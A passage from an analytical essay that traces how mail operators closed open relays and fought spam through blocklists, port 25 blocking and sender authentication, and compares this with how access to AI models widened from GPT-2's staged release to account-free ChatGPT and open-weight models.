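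Xtra, a second provider called Actrix and the accounting firm KPMG obtained a High Court injunction that required ORBS to remove them. According to Gifford, ORBS closed the following month, when Brown's company, which had paid for it, collapsed. In September 2001 Brown lost a defamation suit brought by the former head of New Zealand's domain registry. The Register's *Ex-ORBS owner loses defamation suit* (2001) reports that Brown had to pay NZ$42,000 and had represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer.

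### The lawsuits against MAPS

The companies that sued MAPS were bulk mailers and a hosting firm, and their cases were not about open relays. MAPS's main list, the Realtime Blackhole List, also included companies that MAPS believed sent bulk mail without the recipients' permission. To stay off the list, a mailer might have to adopt verified opt-in, which means adding an address to a mailing list only after the address's owner confirms the request.

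Yesmail, an email marketing company, sued on July 13, 2000. Chief Marketer's *Cease Fire* reports that the two sides suspended the case twelve days later. It ended in August, when Yesmail agreed to use only fully verified lists.

Later in July the market research firm Harris Interactive brought an antitrust suit against MAPS and twelve Internet providers, including Microsoft and AOL. Some of the providers had used the MAPS list to block mail to members of Harris's online survey panels. Microsoft and AOL soon settled, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft, Harris Interactive Reach Anti-Spam Settlement* (2000), and Harris then dropped the case. Chief Marketer's *Split Decision* notes that some of the providers had agreed that Harris was not a spammer and had restored its mail while MAPS still listed it. This supports the defenders' claim that receivers made their own decisions, although it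 took a lawsuit to make these providers reconsider.

In November 2000 MAPS blocklisted about 150 mail servers belonging to Exactis, which said it sent some 500 million emails a month for its clients. MAPS said Exactis had gone back on an agreement to verify addresses. Exactis feared losing clients to competitors with looser rules (Spam Resource, 2001). It sued in federal court in Denver, arguing that its clients were responsible for what they sent (MediaPost, *Exactis Mail Servers Blacklisted; File Lawsuit*, 2000). Its parent company, 24/7 Media, won a restraining order and accused MAPS of "extortionate vigilante control of the Internet" (InternetNews, *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*).

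A federal court in Massachusetts was more sympathetic to MAPS. When Media3, a hosting company, objected to being called "spam-friendly", the court refused it an injunction in January 2001, partly because the description seemed accurate, according to McCullagh's *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (2001). MAPS nevertheless agreed to remove Media3's servers from its blocklist in a confidential settlement that August, as InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001) reports.

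MAPS's legal director had hoped that lawsuits would help to create law on bulk email, according to InternetNews' *24/7, MAPS Clash over Exactis Lawsuit*. But with one temporary order against MAPS, one refusal in its favor and a series of private settlements, the courts had not settled when a blocklist operator could be liable. Whether a mailer had obtained permission was also much harder to establish than whether a server relayed mail. A relay's owner could close it and invite a new test, while Exactis and MAPS had to negotiate over what would count as permission. (Verio, which had enforced the rule against open relays on Gilmore, reportedly threatened in July 2002 to sue a blocklist operator for listing one of its own addresses. Schlichting (2002), in *verio arrogance*, passed the news on with indignation.)

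### Mailing lists and other bystanders

*John Gilmore's proposed principle for anti-spam action* (Gilmore, 2002) uses McCullagh's mailing list, Politech, as its example. SpamCop was blocking Politech because of a neighboring server at the same hosting company. SpamCop said openly that complaints from a host's paying users might succeed where complaints from spam victims had failed. Gilmore objected that SpamCop was using McCullagh and his subscribers, against their will, to pressure someone else.

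These disputes involved two kinds of bystanders. Users of an open relay shared its IP address with the spam, so blocking that address also blocked their mail. Other bystanders used servers with their own addresses, such as Politech's server and the Xtra servers that were not open relays. Receivers could have accepted mail from these servers while still refusing the offenders' mail, but the servers were deliberately blocked as well to create leverage.

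Cohn and Newitz (2004) made the fullest case for legitimate senders whose mail was blocked, in a white paper for EFF about non-commercial mailing lists. Providers regularly blocked alerts that subscribers had requested from MoveOn, a progressive campaigning organization whose lists had two million subscribers. The parents' list at a high school in Berkeley had similar trouble. SpamCop blocklisted Politech after an accused spammer reported McCullagh in revenge, and later wrongly blocklisted it twice more. Senders often learned of a block only when subscribers complained, and some reported waiting two weeks or longer for removal or being asked for a fee. The paper relies on anecdotes and an informal survey, so it does not show how common these failures were. Most of the failures it describes came from filters and spam complaints, and it mentions only briefly that open relays had legitimate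 uses.

EFF had earlier argued in its *Public Interest Position on Junk Email* that an anti-spam measure must let every non-spam message through. Simpson thought this technically impossible, since people disagree about what spam is. Cohn and Newitz accepted that filters make mistakes and asked for ways to correct them. They wanted senders and recipients to be able to find out that a message was blocked and why, and they wanted services to fix errors quickly and judge senders on their own conduct. These requests were easier to meet than EFF's earlier demand, and they would apply equally to AI customers whom a provider wrongly refuses. Vixie, the co-founder of MAPS, was not persuaded. He replied on NANOG, the mailing list for North American network operators, that he rejected all mail from MoveOn on his own server.

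Defenders of the blocklists had a good answer to the complaint about due process for open relays, since the owner could fix the server and ask for removal. Stewart recalled that his provider, Netcom, was blocklisted for its open relays and got off the list after it eventually closed them. In the meantime he sent his mail through another Netcom relay that the list had missed. By 2002 the fix was seldom difficult, since nearly every mail program shipped with open relaying turned off, as the postmaster Ramasubramanian (2002) pointed out. Gilmore refused to close his relay, and in 2020 he was still complaining that spam filters blocked toad.com and that nobody was accountable for their mistakes (Gilmore (2020), *Update on filtered list posts*).

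### Anonymous mail through a closed relay

Some of Gilmore's critics thought he was defending anonymous speech as well as his friends' convenience. An open relay hid senders poorly, because it normally recorded the connecting computer's IP address in the message header. People who wanted stronger anonymity could use an anonymous remailer, a service that removes the sender's name and address from a message and forwards it to the recipient. A careful sender could encrypt the message and route it through several remailers, so that only the first received the sender's address and only the last could read the recipient's.

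A post from November 1995 shows a remailer in use. Its writer had sent a text to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography. When it had not appeared after more than eight hours, he sent it again, encrypted, through the remailer. In the reply by Graves (1995), the quoted message has the remailer's address as its sender, although the writer had signed his name in the text.

Remailers could work with closed relays because no step requires a server to relay mail for a stranger. A message to a remailer is addressed to a local mailbox, and a closed relay accepts such mail from anyone. The remailer then sends the message on as an authorized user of its own mail server, and the recipient's server accepts it as mail for a local user. A receiving administrator could still refuse mail from a remailer's address, and a remailer that spammers abused could end up on a blocklist like any other server.

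Free webmail offered a simpler kind of anonymity. Mitch Halmu, whose company NetSide also ran an open relay on purpose, argued that an open relay was no different from a free email account, and that anyone who blocked his relay should also block free email services that did not identify their customers (Halmu (2001)). He was right that neither identified the sender. But a webmail company could limit how much each account sent and close an account that sent spam, without learning its owner's name. An open relay had no accounts, so its operator could only try to recognize the spammer's next connection.

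## 2002 to 2025: spam moves to other routes and mail providers judge senders

Spam kept growing while mail operators closed their relays. Of the official mail servers Hoffman tested, over 6% were open relays in January 2001 and under 1% were in August 2002. He noted that a typical user's spam had risen significantly over the same months, and concluded that the amount of spam had nothing to do with the number of open relays.

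His figures cannot show that. Spam also depends on how many people have email and how cheaply spammers can reach them. *The Spam Battle 2002* (Krueger, 2002) reported rapid growth in commercial "spamware", programs that harvested addresses, forged headers and sent mail through several relays at once. Spam could have grown for these reasons even if every closed relay had prevented some of it. To measure the effect of closure, we would need to know how much spam people would have received in 2002 if the relays had stayed open, and there is no record of that.

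Hoffman's survey also left out unofficial machines. Spamhaus counted at least 200,000 relays still active in 2002, so spammers still had plenty. One relay could forward many thousands of messages, so spammers could probably have lost most of the relays and still sent almost as much spam.

Spammers' next moves are more informative, especially in cases where someone later closed another of their routes on a known date and measured spam before and after.

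### Open proxies and web forms

At first some spammers used relays in other countries. Krueger thought the campaign against open relays had been remarkably successful in the United States and Western Europe but was slower to reach Asia and Eastern Europe. In 2001 South Korea began connecting its schools to the Internet, and many of the new systems contained open relays. In March 2002 Bill Jones's campaign for governor of California sent advertisements through an open relay at a Korean primary school. Some Western sites responded by refusing all mail from China and Korea.

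Other spammers switched to open proxies. A proxy is a server that makes connections on behalf of other computers. Businesses and schools used proxies to store copies of popular web pages or to filter out pornography, and many of these proxies let anyone connect through them to any machine, including a mail server. Spammers scanned the Internet for these open proxies and sent mail through them to recipients' mail servers.

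Closing relays does not stop this method, because the spammer delivers each message directly to the recipient's mail server. Krueger pointed out that proxies also hid spammers better than relays did, because they did not add the spammer's IP address to the message header.

Krueger describes a third route, through websites. Many had a contact form that ran on a free program called FormMail.pl, and flaws in the program let visitors send mail to any address. The headers of that mail pointed to the owner of the website.

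### Infected home computers

Spammers could use an open proxy only where somebody had left one. During 2003 they began to install their own with the help of virus writers. ASIS International's *What If Freddie Krueger Wrote Code?* (2004) describes how the Sobig worm did this. After infecting a computer, Sobig waited for a second program, Lala, to become available on a certain website. It then installed Lala and deleted itself, which made the infection harder to find. Lala opened a back door and installed a proxy through which whoever controlled the machine could send spam.

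ASIS International attributes the alliance between spammers and virus writers to the closing of relays and the success of blocklists. The expert it quotes on the motive, Joe Stewart of the security company LURHQ, gave a slightly different reason. He said spammers began running their websites through other people's computers because the sites kept getting shut down. The order of events fits the article's explanation, since Spamhaus also describes spammers moving from relays to proxies and then to infected computers. But millions of poorly protected home computers with fast connections would have attracted spammers anyway. Closing relays probably sped up the move, though it is hard to say by how much.

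Security companies disagreed about how much spam came from infected computers. For 2003, Sophos estimated 30% (Pinsent Masons, *Is a RAT sending spam from your PC?*) and MessageLabs estimated more than two-thirds (LinuxSecurity). Sandvine's *Trend analysis* (2004) put the share from home computers and residential networks at up to 80% by June 2004. These companies sold protection against spam or malware, and each probably saw a different sample of mail. Even the lowest estimate is large for a route spammers had only recently begun to use heavily.

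In a May 2004 column, McCullagh reported that customers of Comcast, an American cable company with about 6 million broadband subscribers, sent about 800 million messages a day. Only 100 million of these went through Comcast's own mail servers. Almost all the other 700 million were spam from infected computers, whose owners typically noticed nothing.

Spammers later had these computers do more of the work. Sophos explains that a spammer using a proxy still had to run banks of machines to send every message through it. Home routers, which let several devices share one public IP address, also made many of the proxies unreachable from outside. Newer malware therefore fetched a template and a list of addresses, then wrote and sent the messages itself. A group of infected computers controlled by one operator is called a botnet, and by the mid-2000s botnets had taken over the role that open relays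 had played in 1997.

### The relay list that ran out of work

The relay blocklist ORDB announced its closure on December 18, 2006. Its operators wrote that lists of open relays were no longer the most effective way to stop spam. Andreas Plesner Jacobsen, one of the Danish volunteers who ran ORDB, told Redmond Channel Partner that also listing infected computers would have meant a lot more work and added little to what Spamhaus and others already offered. The volunteers had decided to close ORDB a year earlier but had not got around to it. Jacobsen did not expect people to notice more spam, because so few mail operators still relied on ORDB alone.

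Open relays then made a modest return. In 2012 and 2013, Spamhaus listed about 4,000 of them, about 2% of the number active in 2002, and estimated that spammers were finding at least 10 to 20 new ones a day. Spamhaus found these relays by examining spam rather than testing servers, and said it was missing some.

Few of the new relays came from old software or bad defaults. Some administrators had opened a server temporarily, for instance while moving it, in the belief that spammers no longer looked for relays. Most cases involved a firewall or a spam filter placed in front of a properly closed server. The firewall replaced each outside caller's IP address with its own before passing on the connection. The mail server had the firewall's address on its trusted list, took the stranger for a local user and forwarded the mail. Spamhaus saw the irony that this mostly happened to organizations that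 had made an extra effort at security. (Haug had diagnosed a similar fault in 1999, in a closed server that trusted its neighbors.)

Spammers had never stopped looking for open relays. Word to the Wise's *Open relays* reports that a set of honeypots, servers that look like open relays but deliver nothing, logged over 100,000 attempts to relay mail in March 2010 alone. One spammer had used the same set of Yahoo addresses to collect test messages for over a year. Word to the Wise still considered open relays a smaller problem than infected machines or negligent mail companies. Closing relays had left few open, but the work had to continue because each new kind of equipment could introduce more.

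### Blocking port 25

A home computer that sends spam directly has to connect to the recipient's mail server on port 25. Its owner rarely needs to do this, since they can submit outgoing mail on port 587. An Internet provider can therefore block its home customers' outgoing connections to port 25, except those to its own mail servers.

Comcast began blocking port 25 in June 2004, but only for customers who seemed to be sending spam. About a month later, spam from its network had fallen by 35%, according to Techdirt's *Comcast's Port Blocking Starting To Work* (2004). If that applied to the 700 million daily messages McCullagh reported, the drop was about 245 million a day. The 35% figure was Comcast's own, but traffic estimates from SenderBase, a mail-monitoring service, seemed to confirm it, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Comcast Port 25 Blocks Result In Less Spam* (2004).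 Stronger evidence came in April 2005, in a discussion among operators on the NANOG list. Rand (2005), in *Re: Port 25 - Blacklash*, wrote that some of Comcast's regional markets still did not block port 25 and that those markets emitted more spam. A general decline in spam would not explain why regions of the same company differed at the same time.

Brazil applied the block nationally. In 2009 it ranked first on the Composite Blocking List, a list of IP addresses that had recently sent spam, and the international press called it "the King of Spam". *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil* (Souza and Monteiro, 2017) recounts that some foreign networks refused mail from whole ranges of addresses because they were Brazilian. Yet over 90% of the spam leaving Brazil came from abroad and only passed through infected Brazilian computers, according to *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers,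 2013).

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, companies and civil society, had set up an anti-spam task force in 2004. An abrupt block on port 25 would have stopped millions of customers from sending mail, so the task force decided that mail providers first had to move at least 90% of their customers to port 587. The telephone companies would then block port 25, but only on home and mobile networks. Lawyers worried about customers' contracts, and a pending Internet law raised the question of net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. The telecoms regulator and the industry eventually signed an agreement, with the formal support of consumer groups, and set March 2013 as the deadline.

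CGI.br (2013) announced the results in a press release that April:

| | 2009 | April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian addresses on the list | over 1 million | under 110,000 |
| Share of all listed addresses | 17% | 2% |
| Brazil's rank | 1st | 18th |

By October 2013 Brazil had dropped to 25th, and its count of spam-sending addresses had fallen by almost 90%. A worldwide decline cannot explain this, because the percentages imply that the whole list held roughly 5.9 million addresses in 2009 and 5.5 million in 2013. The number outside Brazil seems to have grown slightly, although the rounding of the 2% makes this uncertain. Some of Brazil's fall may have come before the block, during the four years between the two counts.

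Japan's experience is harder to interpret. IIJ, a Japanese Internet provider, reported that port 25 blocking had dramatically reduced spam from Japan by late 2009. A later IIJ report ranked Japan third among sources of spam, at 6.4%, its highest share yet. The two reports may not conflict, since a country's share can rise when other countries send less, but the improvement in Japan's standing did not last.

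Cloud companies later went through the same thing. In early 2020, more than half of the addresses on one of Spamhaus's lists belonged to two Amazon networks, where spammers rented servers as ordinary customers. Amazon began restricting port 25 by default at the end of January, and its listings fell sharply within weeks, according to Spamhaus's *Amazon Web Services* (2020).

The block makes it harder for some legitimate users to send mail. *Outbound Port 25 Blocking for Dynamic IP Addresses* (Akagiri, Wakamatsu and colleagues, 2017) describes customers who can no longer send because their mail company doesn't offer port 587, and people with mail servers at home who need to get a fixed IP address. Among the ways around the block it describes, a spammer with two connections sends packets through the unblocked one but labels them with the other's address. The protection also lasts only where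 networks maintain it. Spamhaus' *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet*, an undated appeal to network operators, warns that infected phones and hidden proxy software have made the problem "bigger than ever", and names AT&T and Vodafone's German network among those affected.

### The McColo disconnection

Spam fell most sharply after spammers lost the servers they used to control infected computers. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to the people who controlled six major botnets. After the Washington Post presented evidence about McColo's customers, the company's two Internet providers disconnected it on November 11, 2008. The infected computers stayed online but no longer received instructions.

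After McColo went offline, Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other organizations reported falls of 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past blocklists. McColo got back online for a few hours through another network, Telia, and the botnets began sending again during that time, so the fall was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

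*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of incoming mail at a British Internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped. For a few of its customers, the provider discarded mail to nonexistent addresses. This removed up to 900,000 messages on some days before McColo was disconnected and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Mail that the provider refused because of a blocklist also fell by more than spam as a whole. The botnets had apparently been sending the spam that was easiest to catch, so someone whose provider relied on blocklists would have noticed less improvement than the headlines suggested.

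Two of the botnets, Rustock and Srizbi, revived in the last days of November. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008), one security company then estimated spam at under half its earlier level and another at about two-thirds. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam sent less after the disconnection, but the total volume had since recovered completely. eWeek's *Spam* reports the same from Symantec.

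The botnets' owners still had their infected computers and only needed to find new servers to control them, which some did in less than three weeks. A port 25 block like Brazil's instead stops each infected computer from delivering spam directly, for as long as the block stays in place. Faulhaber and Hoepers note that this also lowers the price of infected computers on the criminal market.

The recovery in spam after McColo was disconnected also shows how little Hoffman's comparison could prove. The disconnection prevented a great deal of spam for several weeks, but an analyst who compared only October 2008 with the following spring would have found the same amount of spam and might have concluded that it had no effect. Closing a relay may also have prevented spam until the spammer found another relay, but nobody measured spam often enough in the late 1990s to know.

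### Stolen passwords

Malware also began sending mail through the servers that providers had left open to their customers. In the discussion of Comcast, Golding (2005), a network analyst, wrote that infected computers were already getting around port 25 blocks this way. He recommended that servers require a login, which the standards had allowed since 1999.

Requiring a login stops malware that has no password, so spammers began to steal passwords. According to Spamhaus' *Spam through compromised passwords*, an account on a real mail server is valuable to spammers because other servers are unlikely to block a server that legitimate users also send mail from. Open relays had given spammers the same advantage. According to IIJ, a national security center in Japan reported in 2012 that outsiders had been using customers' accounts at several providers, mostly to send spam. Word to the Wise describes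 a botnet that had specialized in stolen logins for several years and calls it the largest source of botnet spam at the time. A thief who took over a company's account could also pose as an employee and request wire transfers.

To contain the damage, Akagiri and colleagues recommend that providers limit how many recipients each account can send to. A limit of 100 messages would still let a thief reach 10,000 people if each message had 100 recipients. The provider can also lock the account and have the customer choose a new password.

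By the early 2010s spammers were again sending through well-run mail servers, but now they authenticated first. Closing the relays had still helped. Once most were closed, much of the spam came from home computers instead. Home computers do not need to deliver mail directly, so receivers could refuse them as a group and lose little legitimate mail. Spamhaus publishes a list of their addresses for this purpose, the Policy Blocklist, and the British provider that Clayton studied used it. Closing relays probably did as much good by making spam easier to recognize as by making it harder to send, though no study has separated the two effects.

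### Tying mail to a domain

Judging senders by IP address works poorly when a spammer can use thousands of addresses or share one with honest users. Mail providers therefore also began to judge the domain given as a message's source, such as example.com. SMTP lets senders give any domain, so providers first needed a way to check that it was genuine. Three standards that use the domain name system now do this together.

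SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine delivering a message. The owner of example.com publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. When a message arrives with an example.com address in the `MAIL FROM` command, the receiving server checks whether the delivering machine's IP address is on that list. SPF often fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list. A 2004 USENIX article described two other drawbacks. SPF tied people closely to their mail provider, since they could no longer send from their address through whatever server was convenient, and large providers were more likely to adopt it than small ones.

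DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message instead. The sending server uses a secret key to sign the text and some of the headers, and adds the signature to the message. The domain's owner publishes a matching public key, which the receiving server uses to verify that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. A forwarded message usually passes, but a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of each message breaks the signature.

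Neither SPF nor DKIM by itself protects the address the recipient sees in the "From" line. A spammer could pass both checks with its own domain and still display a bank's address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) requires the visible domain to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner publishes a request that receivers take no action on messages that fail, treat them as suspicious or reject them, and can also ask for reports. DMARC first appeared as an informational document in 2015 (Azad, *DMARCbis Is Published*, 2026). The IETF put a revised version on its standards track on May 20, 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

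A message that passes all three checks may still be spam. The checks show that a domain's owner authorized the message, but anyone can register a domain, and receivers often can't find out who did. The checks are useful because they let a provider keep a record of each domain's behavior. Spammers can no longer use the reputation of a domain that applies DMARC strictly, and if they register a new domain, it has no good reputation yet.

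### Rules for bulk senders

For years, senders could choose whether to adopt these standards. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require them of bulk senders, which Google defined as senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy (which may be to do nothing), and let recipients leave marketing lists with one click. They must also keep spam reports below 0.3% of their messages, or fewer than 15 reports per 5,000 messages. In May 2025 Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for mail to Outlook.com and its other consumer addresses, which apply to domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day.

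Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after its rules took effect, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. The drop shows that senders complied, but it doesn't measure how much spam the rules prevented, because the count falls both when a legitimate newsletter adopts DKIM and when a spammer gives up. The security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024 and about 45% in 2025. In 2002, when relays were closing quickly, MessageLabs had found that one message in 11 was spam. The two companies measured different mail, so the comparison is rough, but spam clearly makes up a larger share of email now than it did then. Filters now keep most of it out of people's inboxes.

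Google, Yahoo and Microsoft could impose such rules because they host so many people's mailboxes. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users by Google's count, and many organizations that once ran their own mail servers now pay Google or Microsoft to do it. Today a decision by one of these companies can block as much of a sender's mail as a MAPS listing did when many separate administrators used the list. Senders below the threshold face fewer formal requirements, but Gmail's filters screen their mail too, and they need Gmail to accept it.

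## 2019 to 2024: access to AI models widens

Access to large language models mostly widened over time, whereas mail servers started out open to strangers and closed over several years. In 2019 OpenAI refused to publish its best model, but by 2024 it was letting people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, without an account.

### GPT-2: withheld, then published in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more, though this usually took a few tries. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

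A trained model is largely a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI withheld the weights of the full GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a much smaller version. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the delay would give people time to discuss the risks. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academics who worked on language were mostly critical. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media attention.

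OpenAI then published larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November 2019. Research partners got the bigger ones early, and everyone else could download them later without a credential. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

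That result made OpenAI more cautious, but a later one reassured it, because readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so. OpenAI later wrote in a comment to a US government agency that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

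This was weak evidence because OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers, and the public had until then had access only to the smaller versions. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### GPT-3: an application form and a review

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its next model. In June 2020 it offered access through an API instead and gave three reasons (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would pay for its research. Few organizations could afford to run such large models, and an API would make them available to smaller companies. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by cutting off access, which is impossible once people have the weights.

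The feared uses were much the same as for GPT-2: disinformation, harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). But OpenAI now asked for far more than it had for a download. Applicants for the private beta filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, and tens of thousands of people joined the waiting list. Customers then had to pass a second review before launching a product. OpenAI asked about the product's risks, its end users, and the customer's plans for dealing with misuse. It was most wary of products that would let people generate large amounts of any text they liked.

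The question about end users addressed a limit on what OpenAI could see. A developer's application sends every user's prompts with the developer's own key, so thousands of people may appear to OpenAI as one customer. The closed relay that Haug diagnosed had a similar weakness, because it probably trusted its open neighbors. OpenAI said it would cut off applications that did too little to limit misuse by their users.

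The GPT-3 API began near the top of the four levels of access, where the operator knows who users are and what they intend to do. However, OpenAI relied on what applicants told it in a form, and the form did not verify their identities. Outbound mail had started at the bottom level and moved up only one.

### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

OpenAI ended the waiting list for its GPT-3 API on November 18, 2021. New users in supported countries now had "only to submit their email address" (*OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist*, 2021). OpenAI (2021) credited the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free content filter for developers. It still reviewed developers' apps before launch and monitored their use. It also banned some content, including spam, which it defined as "unsolicited bulk content".

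*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI learned from two years of running its API. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading content under false identities, and for people writing malware with Codex, its programming model. But it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

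OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a precaution, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

OpenAI had named spam as a risk in both 2019 and 2020, so the surprise was probably how common it was compared with political disinformation. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so nobody outside the company could check that comparison. Its detection methods were originally designed to find influence operations, which makes it more significant that other misuse stood out. But a competent propagandist's prompts may look like ordinary political writing, while an advertisement for a miracle cure is easy to recognize.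 The application form may also have deterred some propagandists.

Spam is bulk abuse, which is profitable only when repeated many times. Like a webmail company, an AI provider can make such abuse unprofitable by limiting each account's usage, without learning anyone's name. OpenAI had such limits and found that honest customers also liked them because they kept bills under control.

OpenAI widened access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in the same way, but within months. It started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022 and had dropped the waiting list by September, when DALL·E 2 had over 1.5 million users, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

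### ChatGPT without an account

ChatGPT required an account when it launched in late 2022. People registered with an email address and phone number, or through an existing Google, Microsoft or Apple account, according to Tom's Guide's *You can use ChatGPT without an account* (2024). On April 1, 2024, OpenAI began to let people use it without signing up. Microsoft had already done this with Bing Chat in May 2023, according to gHacks' *ChatGPT no longer requires an account to use*.

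Willison (2024), a programmer, was able to use ChatGPT from a private browser window in California that day. Private windows start without cookies from earlier visits, so OpenAI would have had little besides an IP address to identify him.

Visitors to ChatGPT without an account got GPT-3.5, an older model, and had to sign in to use GPT-4. OpenAI also blocked more categories of prompts and answers for these visitors, without saying which. OpenAI's help page *The ChatGPT home page* says that they could hold only one conversation at a time and that access without an account was not yet available in Europe outside the UK.

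In *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024), OpenAI said it wanted to reach people who were curious about AI but did not want to set up an account. OpenAI had pointed to its experience as evidence of safety when it opened the GPT-3 API, but it did not do so here. A spokesperson quoted in HotHardware's *ChatGPT No Longer Requires An Account If You Don't Need These Features* said only that the company had considered how people might misuse a service without logins, given what GPT-3.5 could do. HotHardware suspected that OpenAI also wanted to train future models on the new visitors' conversations, which it could do unless they opted out.

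### Structured access and the case for downloads

The idea behind these decisions is called structured access. Shevlane (2022) introduced the term in *Structured Access*, with GPT-3 as an early example. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the model, for example by training it without a dangerous skill, or they can be procedural, such as logins, usage limits and rules that the developer enforces by monitoring. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own. Both kinds are much easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's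 servers.

By this definition, GPT-2's staged release was not structured access, because OpenAI had no control over a version once it was public. Shevlane thinks withholding part of a model generally works badly, because users end up knowing either too little to run it or enough to use it however they like. For instance, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and the rest could not run it at all.

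Shevlane recognizes that structured access also gives a few companies a great deal of power over everyone else. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that letting people download models distributes power in the way supporters hope. People who download a model can use it freely but have no say in how others use it. And some tools mostly help people who are already powerful, such as workplace surveillance software, which employees can't use on their bosses.

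That is a reasonable answer to the claim that downloads are more democratic, but people also want downloads because nobody can take them away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Neither group asked a provider for permission, and Mozilla argues that neither could have rented what it needed.

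These examples show the value of downloadable models, but they are weaker evidence that companies should publish their most capable ones, since a model that fits on a phone is much less capable than a frontier model. The main objection to publishing the most capable models is that publication is permanent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a website can stop offering a model, which deters many casual misusers, but the developer cannot recall existing copies or make their owners install a fix. By contrast, the owner of an open relay could stop the relaying at any time by closing it.

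### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit what a provider can achieve by restricting its own API. A user who is refused access can wait for an open-weight model that is about as good.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that wait by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model; Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Companies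 may also have had equally good closed models in private for some time before releasing them.

The gap is wider for hacking, one of the uses that worry providers most. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at about four months for early 2026, but *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months for earlier models. If these gaps persist, a provider that refuses someone a dangerous capability delays them by perhaps half a year, unless they can't afford to run the open-weight version.

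### Which services resembled an open relay

When OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API to everyone in supported countries, it changed how easily people could get a key, not whether they needed one. Even then, the API was not an open relay in the strict sense. Other ways of using a model came closer:

| Way of using a model | What a stranger must show | What the operator can do about abuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API, 2020 | An approved application, then a key | Review the product, monitor its use, withdraw the key |
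| GPT-3 API, from November 2021 | An email address, then a key | The same |
| ChatGPT without an account, 2024 | Nothing | Filter requests, offer a weaker model, require a login again |
| Open model server | Nothing | Add a password or shut it down, if the owner notices |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing, once somebody has a copy |

A model server open to anyone is the closest match to an open mail relay, because its owner often never meant to serve strangers. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to offer ChatGPT without an account. Downloaded weights have no equivalent in the history of email, because the user no longer needs anyone else's server.

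## 2024 to 2026: open model servers, stolen keys and resold access

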